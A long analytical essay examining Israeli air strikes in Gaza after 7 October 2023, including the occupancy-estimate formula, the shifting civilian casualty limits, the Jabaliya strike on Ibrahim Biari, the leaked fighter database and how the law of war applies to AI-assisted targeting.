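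The IDF replied that unguided bombs are standard weapons in developed militaries, and that its aircraft drop them with high precision by calculating the release point. It also said that the "clear majority" of the munitions it used in strikes were precision-guided. CNN had reported in December 2023 that US intelligence put the unguided share at about 45%, which would make about 55% precision-guided, a narrow majority. Neither the IDF nor CNN gave a separate figure for strikes on junior suspects, so the IDF's claim could be correct even if all of those strikes used unguided bombs.

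The size of the bomb also matters more to a family than whether it is guided. On 10 October 2023 an Israeli jet attacked Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, at his siblings' home. His brother said the strike killed 20 members of the extended family as well. Fragments the family found suggest it was a one-ton guided bomb, and it flattened all three storeys. Israel can do much less damage with a different weapon. The magazine New Lines reconstructed five strikes on individuals in and around Beirut and found damage ranging from two entire buildings to a single room.

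### Seven hours between the alert and the strike

An alert shows where a man's phone was when the program sent the alert. One of Abraham's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had taken his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. The source said this incident made him want to speak to a journalist.

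Three sources had witnessed a strike of this kind, and one said it had happened to him many times. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between assessing a target and attacking it. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after last checking where he was. He survived because he had left, but the strike killed two women.

How much a delay matters depends on how often people move. If a man has a 10% chance of leaving in any given hour, the chance that he is still there after seven hours is:

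0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

If the chance of the man leaving in any given hour is only 2%, because most people stay put at night, the chance that he is still home is 87%. Nobody has published actual figures, but either way a second check just before the attack would have caught many departures. Officers sometimes made that check. At other times, a source said, they reasoned that the man had been there in the last few hours and went ahead.

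The target's absence removed the entire military reason for bombing the house. But when nobody checked again, the aircrew had no way to know that the target was absent, so the absence could not stop the strike. The count of civilians was just as old, because officers had made it before the wait began.

### How the software counted the residents

In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time working out how many people were in a house before the air force bombed it. After 7 October, according to +972 Magazine, they largely replaced this work with an automatic calculation. Seventeen soldiers and officials described the same model to Kingsley. Abraham had six sources, so at least eleven of the seventeen were not among them. The evidence for the model is therefore much broader than the evidence for the 20-second review.

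The calculation had three steps:

1. The software took the number of people who lived in the building before the war, based on its size and a list of residents.
2. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size, and compared current phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. This gave the share of people thought to remain in the sector.
3. The software multiplied the two numbers.

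Written as a formula:

estimated people inside = pre-war residents × (phone use in the sector now ÷ phone use there before the war)

In +972 Magazine's example, a house with 10 residents counts as having 5 if half the people had left the neighbourhood. A house with 7 residents in a sector where 35% of people remained would count as having 2.45, and a source confirmed that the results were not always whole numbers. A fractional result isn't necessarily a mistake, but it shows that the number was an average for houses of that size in that sector and that nobody had counted the people in the particular house.

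Both parts of the formula could be wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by accident in the source code of its evacuation website. The data listed a population for each of the 620 blocks, and the figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the figures for, but if it used them in this formula, the first number was already out of date when the war began.

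Phone use is also a poor measure of who remains when the electricity is off. Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions before the war for some 2.3 million people, so many residents shared a phone or had none. If a family with four phones can keep only one charged, three-quarters of its members will appear to have left. Signals can also place a phone in the wrong neighbourhood. Displaced people who shelter with relatives are not on the building's list of residents. One of Abraham's sources recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

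The senior military source who told the Guardian about an algorithm for counting the people left in a building said it gave a green, yellow or red signal, like a traffic light. The army's evacuation map used the same colours for whole areas, with red for crowded ones and green and yellow for relatively empty ones. An academic at Durham University told The New Arab that red meant too many expected deaths to justify an attack. Green could therefore mean that few people remained in the area, that few remained in the building, or that officers could go ahead. An officer who treats a green area as clearance to bomb a house in it assumes that the house has emptied as fast as its neighbours, and the formula is based on the same assumption.

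Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha said the evacuation map was not "100 percent perfect" but gave the army the information it needed. That may well have been true for deciding where infantry could advance.

### Twenty residents and an estimate of five

In a hypothetical case, a building had 20 residents before the war, not counting the target, and a quarter of the sector's people remain. The estimate is 20 × 0.25 = 5. Even if that fraction is exactly right, the actual number inside depends on how the residents decided whether to leave.

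| How the residents decided | Possible number inside | Average | Chance of more than 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | Anything from 0 to 20 | 5 | About 1 in 2.6 million |
| Four households of five, each staying or leaving together | 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 5 | 1 in 256 |
| One extended family, staying or leaving together | 0 or 20 | 5 | 1 in 4 |

Suppose officers may risk 15 civilian deaths, one of the limits that Abraham's sources reported for a junior suspect. The estimate of 5 is within that limit in every row, so the strike goes ahead. In the last row, the building has no civilians in it three times out of four. One time in four, it holds 20, and the strike exceeds the army's own limit without anyone noticing.

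Just Security, a law and policy journal, compares the method with the Allies' estimates of German tank production in the Second World War, which were based on the serial numbers of captured tanks. It finds severe limitations in how the IDF applied the approach. The Allies wanted a total, and the phone model may also give good totals. For 100 buildings like the one in the last row, it predicts 500 people, or five per building. If 25 of the buildings are full and the rest are empty, the total is correct but the estimate for every building is wrong. That error matters because the air force attacks buildings one at a time.

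The tracking alert makes the estimate even less reliable. If a family stays or leaves together, a man who comes home at night is evidence that his family has stayed. In the last row, all 20 relatives are inside whenever the alert is right. In the middle row, if one of the four households is the target's, its five members are inside and each of the other three households has a one-in-four chance of being there, which raises the average from 5 people to 8.75. Some men will have sent their families south and come back alone, and their houses will hold fewer people than estimated. But the army chose houses where it believed at least one resident remained, and estimated how many others were inside as if it had chosen the houses at random. The officers' description of the formula includes no correction for this.

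### Would a full house have stopped the strike?

The what-if test here changes only the number of civilians in the house, from 5 to 20. Gaza's 2.3 million people, divided among 620 sectors, average about 3,700 per sector, so 15 more people raise the sector's share by at most 0.4 percentage points. The estimate rises from 5 to about 5.1, and the strike still goes ahead.

Changing the neighbourhood has a much larger effect. If people return to the surrounding streets until the sector is at 80%, the estimate for the same building rises to 16, which is over the limit and stops the strike even if only the target is inside. A process that relied on this number alone responded to how many people were in the sector and hardly at all to how many were in the house. It therefore tracked neither the commanders' own limit nor the legal duty to take precautions.

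Not every strike relied on that number alone. B. recalled a period with a limit of five when officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home, so the estimated occupancy did sometimes stop a strike. Kingsley also describes much more careful methods. Officers sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or tried to trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building, which could take more than an hour. A full house could well have stopped those strikes. But seven officials and soldiers said officers often lacked the time or resources for such surveillance, particularly with low-ranking suspects early in the war.

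The IDF says that it assesses the expected harm individually for each target, using various methods to make the estimate as accurate as possible. This is consistent with the cases in which the estimate was made carefully. In its statement to the New York Times, the IDF did not address questions about the model.

### Warnings and missing checks

From November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing badly inaccurate assessments, according to two US military officials who spoke to Kingsley. In November and December, Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians. Little or no action followed for at least several weeks, according to internal assessments. In the war's first days, officers may not have known how poor the estimates were, but ignorance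 cannot explain the decisions commanders made after receiving these warnings.

The army could also have found the problem by checking the results of its strikes. In earlier wars, after a strike on a human target, intelligence staff carried out a bomb damage assessment, listening to relatives' phone calls to learn whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this check for junior suspects to save time, so officers learned only whether the building had collapsed before moving on to the next target. Eleven officers told Kingsley that even when the military reviewed a strike, it rarely tried to count the civilian dead, which made it almost impossible for officers to judge whether the model worked.

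A small number of checks would very likely have revealed frequent, large errors in the civilian estimates. If one in four buildings with an estimate of 5 people actually held 20, a random sample of 20 such strikes would have only a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of including none of those buildings. The army checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand before relying on them, but neither Abraham nor Kingsley describes a similar test of the civilian estimates.

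Airwars, a London-based monitor, documented at least 65 incidents in October 2023 that each killed 20 or more civilians. Some of these may have been attacks on senior commanders, in which the army knowingly accepted more civilian deaths, so the count doesn't measure how often the model failed.

The IDF says that commanders assess proportionality with the information they have before a strike, "and naturally not on the basis of its results in hindsight". That is a fair way to judge a single strike, but commanders could have used the results of earlier strikes when assessing later ones, if anyone had collected them.

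## The civilian casualty limits set by commanders

Officers compared the estimated number of civilians in a house with a limit their commanders had already set, which the army called a "collateral damage degree". Commanders changed these limits several times in the first months of the war, so officers could bomb a house that the limit would have ruled out a week earlier.

The New York Times investigation by Kingsley, the fullest dated account, found that within hours of the Hamas attack the military began to permit strikes that could harm up to 20 civilians. Ynet's summary of the investigation, *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, says that in previous operations in Gaza, most strikes went ahead only after officers had determined that no civilians would die. Commanders sometimes allowed up to five civilian deaths and rarely allowed ten or more.

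### The order of 7 October

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, with Hamas fighters still inside Israel, the IDF's senior command gave mid-ranking officers authority to attack thousands of sites in Gaza. They could attack low-ranking fighters whom the army had not treated as important in earlier operations, and each strike could risk up to 20 civilian lives. A senior officer told the New York Times that the military believed Israel's existence was under threat and wanted to carry out thousands of strikes quickly. It also feared that Hezbollah would invade from Lebanon. Senior command usually kept the power to approve strikes for itself, but it could not approve so many that quickly.

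The order raised the civilian casualty limit and lowered the rank of the officer who could approve a strike. If commanders had only raised the limit, a senior officer would still have seen each file and could have asked whether killing this particular man was worth 20 civilian lives. Delegating the authority alone would have led mid-ranking officers to approve more strikes, but under the old limits.

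+972 Magazine's Lavender investigation reported limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for junior suspects eight months before the New York Times published its findings. A., the officer from a target operations room, said the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, and kill 20 civilians in doing so, "even without special permission". He said the army's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for so many civilian deaths.

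American practice in Iraq and Syria was much stricter. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against the Islamic State, said in 2021 that he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and for one on Osama bin Laden it would have been 30. A mid-ranking Israeli officer could risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike on a foot soldier.

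The IDF told the New York Times that this war was "hardly comparable" to others, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels and the use of civilians as human shields. Tunnels and human shields help explain why it was harder to avoid killing civilians in Gaza, but they explain less well why the army would accept more civilian deaths to kill a foot soldier. Fear for Israel's survival explains that better, at least for the first days, though A. said the policy lasted for most of the time he served.

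| Period | Limit on expected civilian deaths per strike | Who could approve it | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier operations in Gaza | Usually 0, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Typically senior command | Ynet |
| From 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 | Up to 20, including for low-ranking fighters | Mid-ranking officers | Ynet |
| First weeks of the war | 15 or 20 for a junior suspect, depending on the source | Officers, without special permission | +972 Magazine |
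| After about a week, according to B. | 5 for a junior suspect, then a higher number | Not stated | +972 Magazine |
| From November 2023 | Half the earlier number for low-priority targets | Not stated | Ynet |
| Various dates in the war | More than 100 for some senior commanders | Senior officers | Ynet |

### How well the accounts fit together

The investigations by +972 and the New York Times agree on the main points. The limits rose sharply after the Hamas attack, officers could risk 15 to 20 civilians to strike a junior suspect, the limit was far higher for strikes on senior commanders, and the army later tightened the rules for low-ranking targets. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and other sources, over 25 of whom had helped approve strikes, and reviewed dozens of military documents. Even if those 25 included all six of +972's officers, the Times had at least 19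 such sources that +972 did not. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) repeats the limit of 20 from the New York Times, so it does not add a third account.

The IDF confirmed to the newspaper that its rules for approving strikes had changed after 7 October, but insisted that its methods were lawful. There is therefore no serious dispute that the rules became looser, though the exact numbers still depend on the officers' accounts and the documents.

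The accounts differ more on how the limit was later reduced. B. recalled that it fell from 15 to 5 after the first week and then rose again, while the New York Times reports that it was halved from 20 to 10 in November. They could both be right if the limits differed between commands or changed more often than either account describes. B. also said that in the first week officers attacked "almost without considering collateral damage" and did not really count the people in each house, so a formal limit of 15 would have had little effect then.

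The two reports also differ on the limits before this war. A source in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) said that the number of civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a senior official had risen from dozens in previous operations to hundreds in this war. The New York Times found that commanders had rarely allowed even ten before the war. That finding covered strikes in general, so a few attacks on senior officials may explain the difference.

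Counts of the dead show that attacks with many civilian deaths were common, but not which limit applied to each attack. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Airwars had credibly reported 306 likely Israeli attacks that killed civilians, 111 of which killed ten or more. That share may be too high, because Airwars had only preliminary information about another 3,358 attacks, and attacks with many victims are probably easier to document. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2024), found that over 60% of the deaths it had verified occurred in incidents that killed at least ten people, though this figure may be skewed in the same way.

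### The daily total of 500

At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, the IDF command issued another order that allowed strikes across Gaza to risk up to 500 civilian lives a day in total. The command removed this limit two days later, and Ynet reports that officers could then approve any number of strikes they considered lawful.

Military sources said the daily limit had been a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, thought mid-level officers might have understood it as a quota of deaths they were expected to reach. No published testimony shows that officers read it that way, and commanders who wanted a quota would have had little reason to abolish the limit.

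Under a limit on each strike, the number of civilians officers may put at risk rises with the number of strikes. By the IDF's count, it struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or nearly 540 a day. If every strike had used the full allowance of 20, officers could have risked about 10,700 civilians a day without breaking the rule for any strike. At the same pace, a daily total of 500 allows an average of less than one civilian per strike.

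The daily total also means that someone has to weigh strikes against each other, because an officer who uses 20 of the day's 500 to kill a foot soldier leaves fewer for a strike on a battalion commander that afternoon. Once the command removed the total, bombs were the only thing a strike on a foot soldier used up that another officer might need. C., one of the Lavender sources, said that because "the targets never end", officers who had to call off an attack simply moved on.

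### When the limit moved

The changes in the limit are close to an experiment, because Lavender's scores and the officers' 20-second check did not depend on how many civilians commanders were willing to kill. If strikes became more or less frequent as the limit changed, while the software and the reviewers stayed the same, the commanders' decisions explain the difference.

The effect of the limit could be large. In a made-up example, the army has tracked 100 junior suspects to their homes. It estimates that 35 of the houses hold 3 civilians each, 45 hold 10 each, 15 hold 18 each and the last 5 hold 30 each.

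| Limit per strike | Strikes permitted | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 105 |
| 15 | 80 | 555 |
| 20 | 95 | 825 |

Lowering the limit from 15 to 5 prevents 45 strikes and reduces the expected deaths by 81%, because it rules out the fuller houses. The change affects only houses whose estimated number of civilians falls between the old limit and the new one, so a house with 3 civilians is bombed under all three limits.

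B.'s testimony comes closest to a real observation of this kind. He said the reduction to five, which ruled out houses with the whole family at home, made it "really difficult for us to attack". He was comparing the same team using the same programs, at most weeks apart. Commanders then raised the number again, which helps rule out some other explanations. The destruction of homes and the flight of their residents made targets harder to find as the war went on, but could not have made a strike permissible again.

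But B. is only one witness, and he gave no counts of strikes before and after each change. He also did not explain why commanders raised the limit. They may have done so because the old limit allowed too few attacks, much as officers reportedly lowered Lavender's cut-off on days with few targets. In that case, commanders set the limit to meet a demand for attacks, and it then determined which houses the air force could bomb. The decision would still have been theirs, but the number would be weak evidence of how they valued a junior fighter's death against his neighbours' lives.

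The overall figures are harder to interpret. Israel used nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined. The weekly average fell by at least four-fifths, from about 4,300 to fewer than 900. Commanders had halved the limit for low-priority strikes in the same period, which fits the theory, but a smaller limit would cause so steep a fall only if most strikes had been close to the old limit.

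Several other things changed at the same time, and any of them could have reduced the bombing without a change in the rules. The IDF began saving munitions in November, American pressure grew, and ground troops entered Gaza. A truce stopped the bombing for a week at the end of the month. The air force had attacked many of its best-known targets in the first days, and Ynet reports that it used up the pre-war target bank almost immediately.

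There is therefore good evidence that the limit set by commanders decided whether officers could attack certain houses, but it does not show how much of the rise and fall in the bombing came from the limit. The IDF's approval logs could help a great deal, because a new order takes effect within hours, while most of the other causes changed over weeks. If approvals of strikes with estimates of 6 to 15 civilian casualties stopped on the day the limit fell to 5 and resumed on the day it rose, little else could explain the pattern.

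### A fixed number and an individual assessment

The IDF denies that a general casualty limit replaced judgment about individual strikes. It told +972 Magazine that it examines "each target" individually, assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of every attack, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. The sources said that the limits applied to all suspected junior militants regardless of rank, importance or age, and that nobody weighed military advantage against civilian harm case by case.

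Part of this disagreement may come from the word "individual". Officers did estimate civilian deaths separately for many houses, however crudely, so that side of the comparison varied from target to target. But according to the sources, commanders had decided only once what a junior fighter's death was worth, and officers applied that value to every man on the list.

Commanders set different limits for different ranks. D., another of the intelligence officers, recalled separate numbers for a brigade commander and a battalion commander. The limits therefore reflected broad differences in military value, but not differences within the lowest class, where a man who built rockets had the same limit as a man who guarded a gate.

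An officer who was allowed to risk 20 civilians was also free, in principle, to refuse a strike that would kill 12 for the sake of a gatekeeper. The IDF's description would be accurate if officers regularly refused such strikes, and the logs could be used to check this. If officers weighed each case, they should have rejected some strikes well below the limit, and more of them as the estimated deaths rose or the target's importance fell. If they instead approved 95% of strikes with an estimate of 20 and almost none with an estimate of 21, that would mean they were simply applying the limit, because one more expected death can't change a moral judgment that much.

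The testimony suggests that officers rarely refused strikes on junior suspects when expected civilian deaths were below the limit. C. said "the only question" was whether the rules on collateral damage allowed them to attack the building. But he and the other sources had seen only part of the system, and the New York Times found that some commanders worked hard to follow the military's protocols while others became much less strict. Five senior officers described the mood with the slang phrase "harbu darbu", which roughly means attacking without restraint.

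A fixed limit on civilian casualties may not satisfy the law of war, which compares the civilian harm expected from a particular attack with the military advantage expected from that attack.

### The attack on Ibrahim Biari

Strikes on senior commanders involved more people and more thought. Senior officers approved those they knew could endanger more than 100 civilians. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* (2025), which draws on accounts from 15 officers from military intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, reports that the army also discussed the expected deaths with American officials in real time. If hurried reviews were the main cause of civilian deaths, this extra attention should have reduced them.

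On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed the crowded Jabaliya refugee camp in northern Gaza. The target was Ibrahim Biari, whom the IDF identified as commander of Hamas's Central Jabaliya Battalion and accused of leading the 7 October attack. According to Airwars, munitions experts told the Guardian that the strike used 2,000-pound bunker-buster bombs.

There is little public evidence of how the army found him. The IDF said he was in a tunnel complex under the buildings. Officers who worked on such attacks told +972 that they often knew a commander's position underground only to within tens or even hundreds of metres, so the air force bombed the whole area. Because area grows with the square of distance, an uncertainty of 200 metres instead of 50 means 16 times as much ground, which in a refugee camp is full of homes.

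Nobody has publicly named the officer who approved the attack. Truthout, reporting on the same investigation, writes that the army had authorised 300 civilian deaths. Mid-ranking officers could approve up to 20, so if the army followed its own rules, someone much more senior approved the attack. Shin Bet or the army's Southern Command often directed strikes on Hamas leaders, and Shin Bet joined the IDF in defending this one.

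Airwars found that the strike killed at least 126 civilians, including 69 children. The director of the nearby Indonesian Hospital reported another 280 injured. Common Dreams gives the upper end of Airwars's estimate as 136 and reports that researchers had identified 116 of the dead by name, almost all of whom died with at least one relative. Israel attacked the camp again the next day, and Airwars separately counts at least 86 civilian deaths from that strike. Some reports combine the deaths from both days, which overstates the toll of the attack on Biari.

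The 126 recorded civilian deaths were less than half of the 300 that the army had reportedly authorised. It is unclear whether 300 was the planners' estimate or a ceiling they did not expect to reach. In either case, commanders had accepted a higher toll before the aircraft took off, so the deaths did not mean that the procedure had gone wrong.

The IDF justified the attack as a wide strike on a battalion that had taken over civilian buildings, and said that it had damaged Hamas's ability to direct its forces against Israeli soldiers. It said that many fighters died with Biari and that the tunnels under the buildings collapsed. The Week's *Israel bombed Gaza's crowded Jabaliya refugee camp to kill Hamas leader underneath* reports that the military put the number of fighters killed at "dozens". Hamas denied that any commander was there. The number matters a great deal to the IDF's case because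 the strike killed about 2.5 civilians per fighter if 50 fighters died, but at least 126 civilians for one fighter if only Biari did.

The IDF also said it had told residents to move south. In Ynet's *Battles in Jabaliya*, the IDF and Shin Bet claim that the building's occupants received a warning to leave minutes before the bombing. The officers in the tunnels investigation said attacks of this kind came without warning. A few minutes would have given families very little time to get clear of bombs that brought down several buildings, and a useful warning to the residents would probably have alerted Biari too.

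### What more deliberation achieved

The army also accepted many civilian deaths to kill commanders other than Biari. +972 Magazine reports that it authorised about 300 to kill Ayman Nofal, the commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, on 17 October. On 2 December, it bombed the Shuja'iya neighbourhood to kill Wisam Farhat, a battalion commander like Biari, and B. said officers knew the strike would kill over 100 civilians. By then the army had lowered the limit for low-priority targets, but evidently not for senior commanders.

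Senior officers reviewed these attacks because so many people could die in them, so comparing them with strikes on foot soldiers doesn't show that deliberation leads to more deaths. Airwars also couldn't investigate the strikes that senior officers rejected, because they never took place, and nobody outside the IDF knows how many there were.

In 2014, before bombing the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, the Islamic Jihad commander, the IDF telephoned his neighbours and used a "roof knock", a procedure to warn residents that an attack is coming. Everyone left, including al-Najjar, and nobody was hurt. In 2023, without any warning, the IDF bombed a house he was visiting and killed him and 20 relatives. Both times the army knew who he was, had time to plan, and had reason to plan more carefully because of his rank. But it was willing to let him escape to protect the people around him only in 2014.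 Only a change in what commanders wanted explains the different results.

Senior officers could also consider only the information they received. In an NZ Herald article, a former senior military official said that intelligence reports to the leadership did not show whether findings came from human analysts or AI, which made the findings hard to evaluate. A source told +972 in 2023 that the army sometimes saved time by bombing a wide area around a phone's approximate position, when a little more work would have located the target more precisely. Spending an hour on that work might have saved more people than debating for the same time whether the target was worth 300 lives.

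The limit also leaves out the chance that the strike will miss its target:

expected civilian deaths for each commander killed = civilian deaths per strike ÷ chance that the strike kills him

A limit of 200 civilian deaths per strike would permit an attack that would kill 150 civilians and had a 50% chance of killing the commander. With those odds, the army would kill an average of 300 civilians for each commander killed. In at least three major attacks on tunnels, the army did kill scores of civilians while the intended target survived.

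The strike of 10 November 2023 on Ahmed Ghandour, commander of Hamas's Northern Gaza Brigade, is a harder test of what careful approval could do, because it put Israelis at risk. Three security sources told +972 Magazine that vague intelligence before the strike had indicated a "medium likelihood" of hostages at the site. The strike went ahead and killed three hostages. The army told their families that it had not known the hostages were there.

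Commanders called off strikes when they had specific, definite intelligence that a hostage was present. When the intelligence was unclear, they did not have to rule out the possibility, so more time and more senior reviewers could not protect hostages whose presence was uncertain. One of the three sources said the planners had assumed that any hostages there were already dead, and that they might have acted differently if Ghandour had been less important.

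### The army's count of fighters killed

In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported figures from a classified Israeli military intelligence database of fighters in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the database listed 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, the army was certain it had killed 7,330 of them and thought another 1,570 were probably dead.

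The Gaza Health Ministry's death toll at the time was 53,000. If every fighter in the database who had died was also in that toll, the calculation is:

share not listed as fighters = (53,000 − 8,900) ÷ 53,000 ≈ 83%

About five other people died for each named fighter. Counting only the fighters whose deaths were certain raises the other people's share of the dead to 86%. Israeli officials had publicly claimed far lower ratios. Military spokesman Jonathan Conricus said in December 2023 that Israel had killed two civilians for every fighter, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later said the ratio was about one to one.

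The 83% civilian share is an estimate and could be too high or too low. The database leaves out fighters whom the army killed but could not identify, and people who fought without belonging to either group. Including them would lower the share. The true death toll may be tens of thousands higher than the ministry's, which would probably raise the share. The list of fighters reportedly comes from captured documents that the journalists could not verify. They obtained only the totals, not the names or the intelligence behind each one.

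The official ratios could be right only if the dead included many fighters the army had not named. Two civilian deaths for every fighter would mean that about 17,700 of the 53,000 dead were fighters, almost twice as many as the army had named. Military sources gave figures of that size at the time, and one came from an older Southern Command database that listed no names. Intelligence sources told the journalists that this database relied on officers' reports from the field and was exaggerated. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," said one who had accompanied troops.

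In late July, the IDF told +972 and Local Call that counting the dead was a complex intelligence process, and did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian had asked about the same figures, it said it wanted to "rephrase" and called them incorrect, without explaining why or offering others. It confirmed that the database exists. The unexplained denial is weak evidence against the army's own records, though the first reply isn't an admission, since press officers sometimes reply without checking.

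These figures can't measure the effect of the casualty limits. They cover deaths from every kind of attack over 19 months of war, including those by artillery and ground troops, while the limits in the testimony applied to air strikes, mostly in the first weeks. An average of five civilians killed for each fighter is also compatible with a limit of 20, because many strikes would have killed fewer civilians than the limit allowed. The civilian share seems to have risen later. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data on the renewed offensive that began in March 2025 from Acled, an independent group that tracks political violence. This offensive began long after the army had reportedly stopped attacking large numbers of junior suspects at home, so the early limits cannot explain the whole pattern.

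The database could be more useful for checking Lavender. If the captured membership records are genuine and nearly complete, and 90% of the 37,000 people Lavender listed belonged to an armed wing, about 33,000 of them should appear in the database. The IDF holds both lists and could compare the names.

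## What the law of war required of those who approved strikes

Under the law of war, whether a strike was lawful depends on whether the target was a fighter (distinction), whether the attacker did what he could to check (precautions), and whether the attack would harm civilians excessively (proportionality). The law does not mention scores, cut-offs or casualty limits. Michael Schmitt, the West Point professor who commented on the daily limit of 500, sets out the three rules in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024).

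The most detailed text of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that Israel has not joined. Israel must still obey customary law, and Schmitt notes that Israel accepts the treaty's definition of a military objective as custom. Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is probably custom too (*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, *Israel Law Review*, 2025). The argument over Lavender is therefore mainly about what the rules require in practice and what the officers did.

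### Who counts as a fighter

A state's soldier is a lawful target even when asleep, because he belongs to its army. Hamas is not a state, and the Lieber Institute's *Why Yahya Sinwar Was Not Hors de Combat* treats the war as one between a state and an armed group, though it accepts that others may reasonably disagree. On that basis, the IDF may attack a person only while he belongs to an organised armed group or is directly taking part in hostilities. Few men take part in hostilities at home at night, so the strikes on homes depended almost entirely on the targets' membership of an armed group.

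Lawyers disagree about who is a member of an armed group. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts only people whose continuing function is to fight. Others would include anyone in the armed wing, even a cook, as they would in a national army. Under the wider view, more of the people on Lavender's list are lawful targets. But neither view covers a rescue worker or a ministry clerk with no role in the armed wing. If the developers labelled such people as operatives, as one of Abraham's sources said, they made a legal mistake before the program calculated anything.

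Wolf divides targeting into stages, beginning with the decision about which classes of people an army may lawfully attack. He sees no sign that Lavender played a substantial role in that decision, which people probably made as they would have without software. That seems right for the formal decision to target Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives, though the choice of training examples partly determined whom that decision covered. Klaudia Klonowska, who surveyed expert reactions in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), calls the choice of labels crucial and notes that commentators had largely ignored the engineers.

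The law doesn't forbid an army from relying on indirect signs. Wolf gives the example of a uniform, which is only evidence that a soldier belongs to the enemy's forces. That membership is what makes him a lawful target. When Hamas fighters dress as civilians, the opposing army lacks this evidence and has to combine weaker signs. A score built from phone records can therefore be a lawful way to look for fighters if it is reliable enough.

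### How sure a commander must be

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. If any doubt were enough, almost every attack on an armed group would be unlawful. Schmitt gives the working standard as "reasonable grounds to believe" that a target is lawful, which depends on the circumstances and has no fixed percentage of certainty. Israel's Supreme Court set a demanding version of this standard in a 2006 ruling on targeted killings, which required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities and placed a heavy burden of proof on the army.

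Lavender's reported 90% accuracy did not alone give officers reasonable grounds for attacking everyone on its list, because the figure was an average. A nine-in-ten chance that a man is a fighter may well be enough in some situations, such as a firefight. But officers reportedly lowered the cut-off when they ran short of targets, and in the earlier invented example, only 30% of the men added by a looser cut-off were fighters. An officer who knew nothing else about one of those men would have more reason to think him a civilian than a fighter, and so would not have reasonable grounds for killing him.

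Sylvia (2025) warns that a low threshold for identifying targets could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate even if the systems work well. Wolf says that if the human reviewer doesn't correct an extremely high rate of false positives, the attacks may be indiscriminate and so unlawful. If fewer errors get through, he lets commanders consider how many real fighters a stricter cut-off would miss. An urgent need for targets can therefore affect how much checking the law requires, but it can't make a civilian a lawful target.

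Rehak and Woodcock examine Lavender under the law of war in *Automating civilian harm*. If Rehak is right that such systems exist to produce civilian harm, the strikes broke the ban on attacking civilians, and neither checking targets nor weighing civilian harm against military advantage could have made them lawful. If commanders instead tolerated known errors, the strikes' legality depends on how many errors there were and what the army could have done to reduce them.

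### Whether 20 seconds could be enough

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian. "Feasible" means practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf points out that this rule is unusual because a state can argue that a particular check would have been too burdensome, though it can't excuse a deliberate attack on civilians on that ground. In his view, the law requires a check when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military burden.

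The earlier hypothetical 20-minute review shows how this comparison might work. For every 100 names, it caught 8 of the 10 wrong ones and took about 33 hours of officers' time. If the army would otherwise have bombed all 100 men at home, and each strike on a wrong man would have killed him and four relatives, the review would save 40 people, or one for every 50 minutes of an officer's time. The review also wrongly rejected nine real fighters, which is a military loss. But officers described these men as so unimportant that the army later stopped attacking them in bulk, so it would be hard to argue that missing nine of them made the review infeasible.

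The law allows for troops under fire from a window having only seconds to decide, but a suspect at home is a different case. Schmitt himself writes that an officer can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, while someone who may be taking part in hostilities but isn't in a firefight demands "far greater effort". After an officer approved a name, the tracking software might not detect the man at home for hours or days, and officers could have used that time to examine his file without delaying the strike. Commanders may have wanted to act fast in the first days because they feared for Israel's survival, but that doesn't explain why nobody examined the file during the wait.

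Schmitt calls the allegations "exceptionally troubling" if taken at face value, but he thinks the 20-second criticism covers only one step of a longer process. He says a more senior intelligence officer vets an analyst's conclusion, and a planning cell that may include legal advisers then decides whether and how to attack. He bases this account on media reports, official explanations, his own experience and talks with targeting experts, and says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF used the systems.

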